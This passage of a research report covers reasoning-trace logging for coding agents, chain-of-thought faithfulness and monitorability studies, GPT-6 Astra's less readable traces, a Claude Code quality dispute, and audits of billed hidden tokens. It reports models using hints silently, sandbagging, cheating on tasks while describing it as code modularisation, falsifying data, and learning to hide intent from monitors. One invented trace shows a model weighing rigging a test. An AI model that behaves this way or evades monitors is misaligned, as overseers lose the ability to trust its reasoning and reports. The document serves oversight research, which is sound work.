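**Sub-agents** are separate agents that the main agent starts for part of a task. Each has its own session file, and the main file contains only the instructions the sub-agent received and usually its report. The computer that SkyWalking studied had 62 main files and 2,908 sub-agent files, so a researcher who read only the main files would have missed most of the model's work. A search of the folder named `subagents` found only 107 of the sub-agent files, because almost all the rest were in folders further down.

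Hooks in the user's settings also run inside sub-agents and receive the sub-agent's ID, and the `SubagentStop` event provides the path to the sub-agent's transcript. The event's field for the final message is less reliable, because in recent versions some sub-agents deliver their report through a special tool, and the field may then contain only a closing remark.

If thinking is switched off mid-turn, the record has a gap that looks as if the model could have reasoned but didn't. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs the settings for that request and for earlier requests in the same turn.

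**Missing versions and settings** are a problem because no single record in Claude Code has them all. A hook that runs at a tool call receives the effort level but not the model, which is in the session file. In the versions SkyWalking studied, the session file lacked the effort level. Session files from before version 2.1.253 also lacked the instructions and tool descriptions that Claude Code gives the model, but those from its VS Code extension had them by version 2.1.259.

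A user may also change models partway through a run. Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read thinking blocks from Fable 5.1, so the server drops them when a user switches from Fable to Opus. The log still shows a continuous conversation, although the second model never received the first one's reasoning. Switching from Opus to Fable on Anthropic's own API keeps the thinking blocks. The `PostModelSwitch` hook records model changes, including those that Claude Code makes automatically.

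### The minimum for a reusable record

The record of an agent run should let someone who was not present put the steps in order, tell what kind of reasoning text they have, and repeat the run with the same settings. Apache SkyWalking's *Session Data* is a useful model for ordering the steps. Each file begins with a line that records the format version, the converter version, the original file, the session, and whether the file belongs to the main agent or a sub-agent.

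The table lists the fields a record needs and where a Claude Code user can get them.

| Field | Source | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Session, prompt, response and tool-call IDs | Hooks and session file | To join reasoning, actions and results |
| Main agent or sub-agent, and position in the file | Session file | To keep the order, since timestamps can be wrong |
| Exact model for each response | Session file | To detect a switch partway through |
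| Effort level | Hook | To compare runs |
| Thinking and display settings | Saved API request | To explain a missing or empty block |
| Version of the agent program | Session file | To interpret formats and defaults that change |
| Instructions and tool descriptions | Recent session files or saved API request | To know what the model was told |
| Every user message, including those typed during the run | Session file | To separate the user's decisions from the model's |
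| Every thinking block with its original type, even if empty | Session file | To tell omitted, redacted and absent reasoning apart |
| Kind of reasoning text: raw, summary or progress update | Added by the researcher, from the model and settings | To avoid treating a paraphrase as the trace |
| Reasoning-token count and reason for stopping | API response | To detect hidden or interrupted reasoning |
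| Tool input and result, with any changes by hooks | Hooks and session file | To show what ran and what the model received |
| Compactions, interruptions and errors | Hooks and session file | To mark where context or records are missing |

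## What the raw trace shows that summaries and actions do not

Even a complete reasoning trace can leave out what decided the model's answer, and a summary of that trace cannot add it back. This limits what researchers lose when a developer withholds the raw text. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that traces do not reliably explain easy answers but are good for detecting misbehaviour that takes a model some effort to work out. Most of the experiments compare traces with actions, and few test summaries directly.

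### Hints that the trace leaves out

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the usual evidence against taking traces at face value. In this Anthropic experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often used hints without mentioning them. The researchers inferred that a model had used a hint if adding it to the question made the model switch to the hinted answer. Some hints were closer to cheating than to advice, such as code that seemed to grade the question and accepted only the answer A, or made-up data about the question that contained the answer.

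*Unreliable narrators*, an overview from the Canadian AI institute Amii, compares a trace to the explanation a tutor might give a student. The trace describes a sensible way to reach the answer, but the model may have reached it differently.

How openly a model acknowledges a hint depends on both the model and the hint. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* scores models on a combination of faithfulness and how much of the reasoning the trace spells out. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 81.7%, and Qwen 2.5 72B, an ordinary model from the same company, scored 43.9%. When the prompt presented the hint as unethically obtained, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43.8 percentage points higher than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reasoning models' traces therefore seem to be better evidence than the steps that ordinary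 models write on request.

Researchers can find unfaithful traces without planting hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for them on standard test questions. One sign is self-contradiction. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer yes again to the reverse question, and give a different argument each time. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that in grade-school mathematics, models often reached the right answer through an invalid derivation, especially on harder problems, although the experiment created no incentive to hide the reasoning.

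According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), information from the prompt can reach the answer through the trace or bypass it. If a hint bypasses the trace, the trace may contain a sound argument that had no part in producing the answer.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) replied to people who had concluded from such results that traces are useless for monitoring. METR agreed that nobody should take everything in a trace at face value, but objected that the hints were too easy. A model can read "the answer is A" and use it without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the hint to appear in the trace. METR tried three of Anthropic's hints and found that every model it tested could work out the hinted answer almost every time with no written reasoning.

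METR then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, a fake record of a code change gives the expected answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. In another, an email contains a riddle about a donkey eating pasta and an instruction to add 4 to the solution. METR paired the clues with mathematics questions that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The questions were not multiple choice, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

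In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and it may have misjudged even those.

This result depends on a generous definition of faithfulness. METR accepted a trace if it mentioned the clue or contained every major step in working it out. If the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it multiplied 8 by 2 in a dream, then adds 7, METR would count the trace as faithful because it contains all the arithmetic, even though the claim about the dream is false. Under a stricter definition that required the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

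For catching misbehaviour, whether a reader can tell that the model used a clue matters more than whether the trace mentions it. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the question, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had really solved the problem. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on the easiest clues, which the models often didn't mention. A trace that reaches the answer to a difficult problem without solving it is suspicious even if it never mentions a clue. A summary could easily lose that evidence, since a summariser might describe a failed attempt and a lucky-looking answer as a solution.

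METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get these results. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85% of the time. The prompt may also have made the traces more revealing about the clues. To check this, expert prompt writers from the security company Gray Swan spent 119 hours trying to make the traces less revealing. METR concluded that its results held up under modest pressure of this kind.

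A monitor can also fail when it has all the information it needs. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had open-weight models look for security flaws in code. A jury of three OpenAI models graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the raw trace, the model's answer and the right answer. On 59 analyses by one DeepSeek model, the jury agreed with the human grades 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have reached by grading every analysis as correct.

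In one case, the model claimed that null characters hidden in text could make a program write past the end of its memory. This could not happen as described, because all the functions involved stop at the first null character. The jury accepted the claim unanimously, but two human reviewers rejected it. Across three models, the jury identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. The human reviewers agreed with each other moderately well, so people could learn more from the same material than the jury did.

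In another experiment, Li and colleagues found that a monitor could identify which answers a hint had changed, but a simple rule that used only the final answer could too. To find out what a trace adds, researchers have to compare a monitor that has the trace with one that doesn't.

### Monitors with traces and monitors with actions

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) made that comparison with a large set of tests, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the tests to newer models. In each test, a model carries out a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. Some tests add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and the monitor must judge whether it influenced the answer. Others use problems with few possible solutions, and the monitor must identify which steps the model took. The rest concern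 a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

OpenAI varies what the monitor can read. One version gets the prompt and the trace. Another gets the prompt, the answer, the tool calls and their results. A third gets both the trace and the actions.

The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0. In both the 2025 and 2026 results, monitors with the trace did substantially better than monitors with only the actions, and longer traces generally gave better scores.

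OpenAI expects monitors to recognise many highly destructive actions without reading any reasoning. The trace matters more when innocent and guilty behaviour look the same from outside. For example, a model that does badly on a test of dangerous skills may lack the skills or may be failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The wrong answers could be identical in both cases, and only the reasoning is likely to contain a decision to fail.

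### GPT-6 Astra's traces reveal less

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that the model's traces were less useful to monitors than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short public statement, lists this decline among the most important facts about the launch.

| What the monitor reads | Score on Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| Prompt and trace | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for long traces |
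| Prompt and actions | Higher |
| Prompt, trace and actions | Lower at most output lengths |

Most of the decline came from shorter traces. At medium effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol, sometimes nothing or almost nothing, and its traces scored lower on nearly every test. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long traces of similar length.

Two tests were exceptions. In one, based on health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces seemed unrelated to the change. Oddly, Astra's final answers on the same test mentioned the influence more often than Sol's did. A monitor with only the trace could therefore miss an influence that was mentioned in Astra's answer to the user.

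The better scores for actions are also less reassuring than they look. On one test, both models secretly passed on the same confidential figures while doing another job. Monitors caught Astra more often because it hid the figures in more conspicuous places. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was no less intent on hiding the violation but was worse at it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) separately gave Astra competition mathematics problems and allowed it no written reasoning before the answer. Astra solved half of the problems at a difficulty that takes a person about 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautioned that Astra might have encountered some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. In 2025, METR found traces most informative on tasks that a model could not do without them. If AISI's result holds, fewer tasks now meet that condition, which weakens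 METR's reassurance.

AISI also found that Astra followed instructions about the form of its trace on 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. This ability, called controllability, is a concern because a model that can shape its trace on request might also shape it to avoid detection. Astra sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI told it to, though OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

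*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) suggests that models with more controllable traces may reveal less in them, even when nobody asks the models to hide anything. It compared OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b with a version modified to have more controllable traces. The modified model was less monitorable on several tests, and it seemed to complete side tasks without mentioning them in its trace. Its shorter traces accounted for part of the difference, but on some tests it was still less monitorable when traces of similar length were compared.

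OpenAI does not know why Astra became more controllable. The increase occurred during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), alongside Astra's growing ability to work without a trace. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in the model's architecture did not cause the increase.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, because its tests indicated that the model was better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 programming tasks from OpenAI's staff, monitors flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. But OpenAI judged misbehaviour in these runs by reading the model's reasoning, so a model that wrote down less of it could have received fewer flags without behaving better. A test based on actions is stronger evidence. On hacking exercises chosen for their extreme difficulty, Sol seriously attempted to cheat by attacking a forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at its highest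 effort, and Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning that readers should weigh the absence of observed failures against the limits of its monitoring.

### Few direct tests of summaries

None of these comparisons included a monitor that read summaries. OpenAI's tests used raw traces, and METR also worked from the model's own reasoning text. Li and colleagues treat summaries as a separate kind of evidence and warn that they may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They left testing this to future work.

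The test would be simple with an open-weight model. A researcher could save the raw traces from runs in which the model did and did not misbehave, have a second model summarise them, and give the traces to one monitor and the summaries to another. If the monitor reading the summaries missed more misbehaviour, the difference would measure what the summaries lost. The main weakness is that the researcher's summariser might behave differently from Anthropic's or OpenAI's, whose instructions are not public.

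Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, recovered hidden reasoning from commercial models and found it more detailed than the companies' own summaries. They could not be certain that the recovered text matched the original exactly, but its length was close to the number of reasoning tokens the companies reported. The extra detail does not always add evidence, since a trace may contain a lot of repetition and a good summary could keep the one sentence that matters.

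When AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyber attacks through OpenAI's ordinary API, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing. AISI had planned to monitor such tests by reading the summaries, and it warned that so many gaps could undermine this method.

### What a summariser can leave out

A summariser has to select what to keep without information about what the reader is looking for. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the "key ideas" of Claude's thinking. For a programmer, those are the ideas that led to the solution, but a safety researcher may care more about one that came up in the thinking and was dropped.

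The login repair from the previous section shows how this could happen. The summary of Claude's second step was: "Retries reuse the old token. Refreshing it before every request would also work but would slow them all down. Change only the retry." The raw trace behind it might have been this (also invented):

> Retries reuse the old token. Could just make logins last longer in the test, then it passes. No, they want the bug fixed. Folder names look generated, maybe this is an eval. Refresh before every request? Works but slow. Is refresh() safe to call twice? Not sure. stale tok → rfrsh on retry only. Go.

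Every statement in the summary is true, but the summary leaves out that Claude thought about rigging the test, suspected it was being evaluated, and was unsure whether its repair was safe. It also turns the shorthand at the end of the trace into a normal sentence.

OpenAI's system card includes a trace in which GPT-5.5 answers a physics question under an instruction to alternate capital and small letters in its reasoning. The trace shows hesitation over whether to comply, with remarks such as "Need perhaps no analysis?", before the model ignores the instruction and solves the problem. A summary might mention only the physics and leave out the hesitation that would interest a researcher studying how models respond to strange instructions.

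Odd language is harder to summarise faithfully because the summariser may misinterpret it. AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5 and more often uses phrases whose meaning is unclear. People can still follow most of it, but AISI has early evidence that the text becomes harder to read later in long tasks. A summariser that turns unclear phrases into fluent English has to guess their meaning, and the reader cannot tell where it guessed. Summaries would also hide any gradual decline in legibility from one model to the next.

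A model's remarks in its trace about being tested can change how its results should be interpreted. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran a simulated research task in which Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo also had access for two days to a version of Astra with a visible trace. In Apollo's tests, Astra wrote that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort level and 50.6% at the highest. Because of these remarks and the limited time for testing, Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence that Astra was well aligned. It could not check Sol for similar remarks because it had no access to that model's traces.

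Plans that a model considers and then discards rarely show in its actions. On the difficult hacking exercises, OpenAI checked whether models thought about contacting other AI agents, which was not part of the task. Sol speculated about this in 43% of the runs that OpenAI sampled. Astra considered doing so in just under 4% of runs but arguably tried to make contact in only 0.2%, so a log of its actions would not have shown most of the cases.

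A change of wording can mislead a monitor. On programming tasks that the models could complete only by cheating, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same sort of workaround as ordinary code modularisation (dividing a program into separate parts). OpenAI did not consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but its monitor missed more of Astra's cheating than of Sol's, partly because of the milder wording. A summariser could make an honest trace misleading in the same way by replacing "bypass the check" with "restructure the code".

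The raw trace also shows the order of the reasoning. OpenAI distinguishes a model that only thinks about how it will be graded from one that acts on that thought in a way that undermines the test. Its monitor has to determine from the trace whether the behaviour followed from the thought about grading. A summary that reordered the same points could make one case look like the other.

None of these cases has a matching summary to compare with the raw trace, so they are evidence of what summaries could lose, but not of how often that happens.

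Researchers who have only a summary also can't run experiments that alter the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work on Claude in which researchers cut a chain of reasoning short, inserted mistakes or rephrased it to see whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after someone breaks a crucial step, the answer probably did not depend on that step. Editing a summary can't test this, because the model never reads the summary.

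### Hidden traces and training pressure

The safety argument for hiding traces from users, which Korbak and colleagues raised in 2025, is that if customers can read a model's alarming reasoning, the company has a reason to train the model not to write it.

Experiments support the concern about training. OpenAI found that strong supervision of the trace can teach a model to hide its intent, and *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* describes two further results. When McCarthy and colleagues (2025) penalised particular strings of text in the trace, models began to encode their reasoning. When Haskins and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that described a monitor, the models learned, without any penalty, to leave misbehaviour out of their traces.

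A developer that wants to keep traces useful has to leave some bad reasoning uncorrected. The developer gives up a chance to improve the model directly in order to keep seeing what goes wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls this loss the monitorability tax.

OpenAI has tried to avoid such pressure by keeping Astra's traces away from the automated graders that score its behaviour in training. It is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of the trace, but this does not rule out small or indirect effects. For example, rewarding shorter or more polished answers might change how the model reasons, even if no grader reads the reasoning.

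The weak point in the argument for hiding traces is that the damage comes from training rather than from people reading them. A developer can show traces and leave them rough, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7. Commercial pressure might make that hard to sustain, but it does not apply in the same way to a small group of researchers who read traces in confidence, because they have no reason to ask for politer reasoning. Apollo, for example, had two days of access to Astra's traces without the traces being shown to the public.

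Researchers could still create pressure if developers trained models to avoid whatever the researchers reported, and so could a company's own monitors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a program that retries a task until its monitor stays quiet selects for runs the monitor cannot catch. A team can make the same mistake more slowly by rewriting prompts and filters until the warnings stop. Hiding traces from customers does not prevent this, so a developer also needs rules about how its own staff use what they read.

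OpenAI showed users only summaries of Astra's reasoning and reported no significant grading of it, but the traces still became less informative. Display and direct grading therefore cannot be the only threats to honest traces. Secrecy may still help preserve them, since Astra's traces might have become even less informative if OpenAI had published them. But the case for keeping them from researchers is weaker, because secrecy did not prevent the decline and outsiders could have helped to investigate it.

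OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are well aligned, but it has not specified the limit. As one alternative, it is exploring activation monitoring, which looks for signs of misbehaviour in the numbers a model computes internally. This would let OpenAI rely less on what the model writes. It would not help researchers who use only the API, because the API does not give them those numbers either.

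## Measuring reasoning that cannot be read, 2025 to 2026

Without the reasoning text, outsiders can still record four things: the number of reasoning tokens the developer reports, the length of the encrypted block, the time each response takes, and which tools the model calls in what order. The first three show at most how much the model reasoned, and outsiders can't check the token count. Tool calls can also show how the model worked, for example that it edited a file without reading it.

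In early 2026, a Claude Code user argued from block lengths and tool calls that Claude had begun to think less and do worse work. The dispute that followed is a good test of what such measurements can show.

### A user's analysis of 6,852 session files

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, filed a complaint on Anthropic's GitHub issue tracker for Claude Code on 2 April 2026, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. TechRadar and other outlets credited the analysis in the complaint to her. The same figures appear in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), which the programmer Ben Vanik posted as benvanik, so the two posts seem to be one piece of evidence. Vanik supplied the logs, and Claude Opus 4.6 analysed them and wrote the text. InfoQ (2026) called the analysis an independent audit,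 although Claude Opus 4.6 was the model that users were complaining about.

The logs cover four programming projects from 30 January to 1 April 2026 and contain 17,871 thinking blocks and 234,760 tool calls. In early March, Claude Code began sending a header, `redact-thinking-2026-02-12`, that made Anthropic's server leave out the thinking text. Despite the header's name, this was omitted thinking, not redacted thinking. The share of blocks without text rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 58.4% on 8 March, and was 100% from 12 March.

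The analysis used the length of the encrypted `signature` field to estimate how much Claude thought after the thinking text disappeared. In the 7,146 blocks that had both text and a signature, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971. The published figures work out to about 2.65 signature characters per character of text, so a signature of 1,464 characters corresponds to about 553 characters of thinking.

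| Period | Blocks without text | Estimated median length of thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 8 February | None | 2,200 characters |
| Late February | None | 720 characters |
| 1 to 5 March | Up to 1.5% | 560 characters |
| From 12 March | All | 600 characters |

The correlation is high, but the readable text on Opus 4.6 was at least partly a summary, so the conversion estimates the length of that text rather than of the raw trace. Nobody could test the conversion on blocks without text, so the last row also assumes that the header did not change the signatures.

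The analysis then compared how Claude worked in three periods:

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Self-corrections in Claude's output, per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

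Claude also replaced whole files more often instead of changing a few lines. These changes are all consistent with one another, and all can be measured without reading the thinking. However, the percentages for the good period imply only about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 in the last period.

Many of the early records are probably missing. Vanik's monthly totals list 5,608 prompts in February but only 1,498 requests to Anthropic's server, and a prompt normally leads to at least one request. He also complained that Claude had deleted his January logs. The February mismatch undermines the claim that March had 80 times as many requests as February, an increase the analysis attributed largely to wasted work.

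Vanik also ran more sessions at once: one to three in February, and five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. About a quarter of March's requests came from sub-agents. If a sub-agent reads a file and reports back, the main agent may edit that file without reading it, which would look careless in these figures.

The most quoted number, 173, is the least reliable. It comes from a script Vanik wrote for Claude Code's `Stop` hook, which made Claude continue if its message contained a phrase such as "should I continue" or "existing bug". The script found a match 173 times between 8 and 25 March and never before. But Vanik added each phrase after a particular incident, and the analysis doesn't give the date he installed the script, so the earlier zero may only mean that the script wasn't running. A matching phrase might also have been true, since some bugs exist before Claude changes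 the code. The published daily counts add up to 176 and the category counts to 149, so neither matches the total.

### Anthropic's reply and postmortem

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, replied on 6 April. He wrote that the header was "a UI-only change" that hid thinking from the interface without affecting the thinking itself or its budget. It was meant to reduce delay, because the server no longer had to produce summaries. Users could restore the summaries with the `showThinkingSummaries` setting.

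Cherny did not dispute that thinking had become shorter in February. He said the causes were the switch to adaptive thinking, which came with the launch of Opus 4.6 on 9 February, and a lower default effort level, introduced on 3 March. The second change came too late to have affected February. He defended both changes as improvements for most users.

Anthropic reversed the effort change the next day. On 23 April it published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, in which it admitted three faults in Claude Code and two related products. It wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models and that the API was unaffected. The table lists the three faults alongside the two changes that Anthropic did not count as faults in the postmortem.

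| Change | In force | Overlap with the user's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive thinking, with Opus 4.6 | From 9 February | All but the first ten days |
| Default effort lowered from high to medium (fault) | 4 March to 7 April | Last four weeks |
| Thinking text hidden | Phased in from 5 to 12 March | Last three to four weeks |
| Bug that dropped earlier thinking (fault) | 26 March to 10 April | Last week |
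| Instruction to write less (fault) | 16 to 20 April | None |

The bug came from an attempt to save money on old sessions. If a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear its older thinking once. Instead, it had the server keep only the latest block of thinking on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude could lose even the reasoning behind the step it was taking. It kept working, "but increasingly without memory of why", as Anthropic put it. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

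This bug was in Claude Code's instructions to the server about what to keep, so a saved copy of the requests would have exposed it. Measuring the length of the thinking blocks would not have, because Claude could have generated thinking of normal length on every turn and lost it on the next.

Anthropic's own tests missed the faults too. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's staff used different builds of Claude Code from the public one. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed thinking also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing public builds. Anthropic did not say whether this change was the March header. If it was, "UI-only" was an incomplete description of the header. Either way, the header removed the summaries from users' session files.

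Under the instruction, Claude was to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. The instruction passed weeks of internal tests, but in a broader set run during the investigation, scores on one test dropped by 3%.

Fortune (2026) reported that some users had felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. Rajesh Jethwa, an executive at a software consultancy, told LeadDev that the postmortem came about seven weeks after the first fault. Willison (2026) took the postmortem as confirmation that the complaints were based on real problems, though he blamed Claude Code rather than the models.

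### Which of the user's inferences survive

There is good evidence that Claude's thinking became shorter in these sessions. Its estimated length fell by 67% while the text was still visible, and Cherny treated the fall as real. However, the comparison may partly be between two models, because the baseline ends on 8 February, the day before the date Cherny gave for Opus 4.6.

The analysis's own weekly figures show that most of the decline in quality came before the text was hidden, which contradicts its claim that the staged hiding "correlates precisely" with the decline. Files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 a week later, before any text disappeared. Estimated thinking was about 560 characters just before the change and 600 after it. This supports Cherny's statement that hiding the text did not reduce the thinking.

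Vanik's post also suggested that Anthropic rationed thinking when its servers were busy. After the text disappeared, the longest hourly median was 8.8 times the shortest, up from 2.6 times before. But the longest came from an hour with only 13 blocks, and the next longest from an hour with 50. Without those two hours, the ratio is again about 2.6.

It is still unclear whether shorter thinking caused the worse work. The faults listed in the postmortem cannot explain the February decline, since the first began on 4 March. Five transcripts that Cherny examined for another user on the forum Hacker News provide some support for a link. All the requests used high effort, but Claude produced no reasoning on the turns where it made up details such as a version number and a list of software packages. It was correct on the turns with deep reasoning. Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking was giving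 some turns too little reasoning and suggested turning it off. The user tried this and reported similarly poor results.

A user might have spotted those turns without reading any reasoning, because a turn with no reasoning usually has no thinking block. For turns with some reasoning, Vanik asked Anthropic to report the number of thinking tokens in each response. Anthropic's API now does this, but a streamed response includes the number only at the end, so it can be lost if the connection breaks.

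### Two runs of equal length

An exact count would have settled how much Claude was thinking, but not how well. Suppose that a model answers the question "Is 223 prime?" twice. (Both traces are invented.) In the first run, it writes:

> Is 223 prime? It's odd, so 2 doesn't divide it. It doesn't end in 0 or 5, so 5 doesn't either. It looks prime. Let me make sure. It's odd, and it doesn't end in 0 or 5. Yes, it looks prime. Once more: odd, no 0 or 5 at the end. So 223 is prime.

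In the second, it writes:

> Is 223 prime? 15 × 15 = 225, so only primes up to 13 matter. 223 is odd, so it isn't divisible by 2. Its digits add to 7, so it isn't divisible by 3. It doesn't end in 0 or 5, so it isn't divisible by 5. 7 × 31 = 217, which leaves a remainder of 6. 11 × 20 = 220, which leaves 3. 13 × 17 = 221, which leaves 2. So 223 is prime.

Suppose two traces are each 100 tokens long. Each text has about 240 characters, so at 2.65 signature characters per character of text, each signature would have about 640 characters.

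| What an outsider can record | Run that repeats itself | Run that checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 100 | 100 |
| Signature length | About 640 characters | About 640 characters |
| Time | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Tool calls | None | None |
| Answer | 223 is prime | 223 is prime |

The records are identical, but only the reasoning in the second run proves the answer. The first run's reasoning would have given the wrong answer for 221, which is odd and doesn't end in 0 or 5 but equals 13 × 17.

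Checking is more likely to leave a trace outside the reasoning in an agent run, where a model may open another file or run a test to check its code. The number of files read per edit is therefore better evidence of care than the length of a signature. Neither measure can show whether the model made a check entirely in its reasoning.

### Auditing the bill for hidden reasoning

A separate line of research asks whether users can at least trust the token counts they pay for. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, designed an audit that keeps the reasoning secret. It relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and on hashes, short codes that change if the underlying data changes. It works like this:

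1. The company splits the hidden reasoning into blocks, for example of 256 tokens. It computes an embedding for each token and each block, using a model that the auditor chose.
2. It hashes the embeddings for each token, then combines the hashes in pairs until one code is left, and sends that code to the auditor. The company can't alter the list of tokens later without changing the code.
3. The user picks blocks at random. For a tenth of the tokens in each, the company hands over the embeddings and the hashes that the auditor needs to recompute the code.
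4. If the codes match, the tokens were in the original list. Two small neural networks then judge whether the tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer.
5. If the auditor isn't satisfied, it samples more blocks. If it runs out of blocks, it flags the company, and the user can ask to see the reasoning itself.

Sun and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1's traces with fake tokens added. The audit detected up to 94.7% of inflated traces when there were three fake tokens for every real one, but only 40.1% when a tenth of the tokens were fake. In separate tests, the networks classified 12% of real blocks as irrelevant to the answer and 17% of real token samples as out of place in their block. An honest company could therefore fail the audit and have to reveal its reasoning.

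Relevance to the answer is a poor test of whether reasoning is genuine, because real reasoning includes dead ends. Sun and colleagues gave a language model the text of real reasoning blocks that their network had wrongly rejected, and the model judged 36.7% of them irrelevant.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, tried to audit bills for hidden reasoning with little cooperation from the company. Their system, PALACE, predicts the length of the reasoning from the question and the answer, and flags bills that differ greatly from the prediction. With one of the small models they tested as auditor, predictions were within 33% of the true length for 88% of general questions, 64% of maths problems, 60% of medical questions and 58% of programming tasks. PALACE still needs training examples from the company that include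 the full reasoning, which companies that hide their traces may refuse to release.

*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest company could beat both audits. It could beat CoIn by adding copies of the real reasoning to the list. Every copied block is relevant, so the audit passed bills inflated by 1,469% on average. Rejecting exact duplicates didn't solve the problem, because adding a few tokens to each copy changed its hash. The company could beat PALACE by rewriting an answer at greater length, which raised the predicted amount of reasoning by 30%. It could raise the prediction by 247% by tampering with the training examples so that the words "Think harder" signalled long reasoning.

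Even access to the text does not guarantee a correct token count, because the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. A statistical audit designed for visible reasoning checks for counts that are too high over many requests. Hoque and colleagues evaded it by adding 10,000 tokens to every tenth request and subtracting 41 from each of the others, which inflated the total by 51%. These results come from simulations and do not show that any company has overcharged its users.

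All three audits depend on evidence that the company controls. Hoque and colleagues suggest having a sealed part of the processor count the tokens and sign a receipt, but a company could feed it invented reasoning unless the receipt also proved that the model generated the tokens. *IMMACULATE* (2026) pursues this kind of proof, using verifiable computation to check that a company ran its model honestly without revealing the model.

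Some agents buy model calls through intermediaries, and the bill might count one call twice and leave out another. In *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) check the bill against receipts signed by the model's provider, which adds 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request.

Even a perfect audit of any of these kinds would pass the run that repeated itself about 223. Hoque and colleagues explicitly exclude this case, because a model that rambles has still generated the tokens and the company can honestly charge for them.

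## Distillation, the failure of the encryption and the tighter rules of 2026

When OpenAI hid o1's reasoning in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason but did not elaborate. Anthropic has since been more direct in *Preserved thinking*, a help article about its newest API rules. The company writes that it encrypts Claude's thinking to prevent illicit distillation, in which another developer trains a model on Claude's outputs without permission.

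In 2026, one research team showed that a rival can benefit from a model's hidden reasoning without reading it, and another showed that the encryption had not kept the reasoning secret.

### Anthropic's accusation against three laboratories

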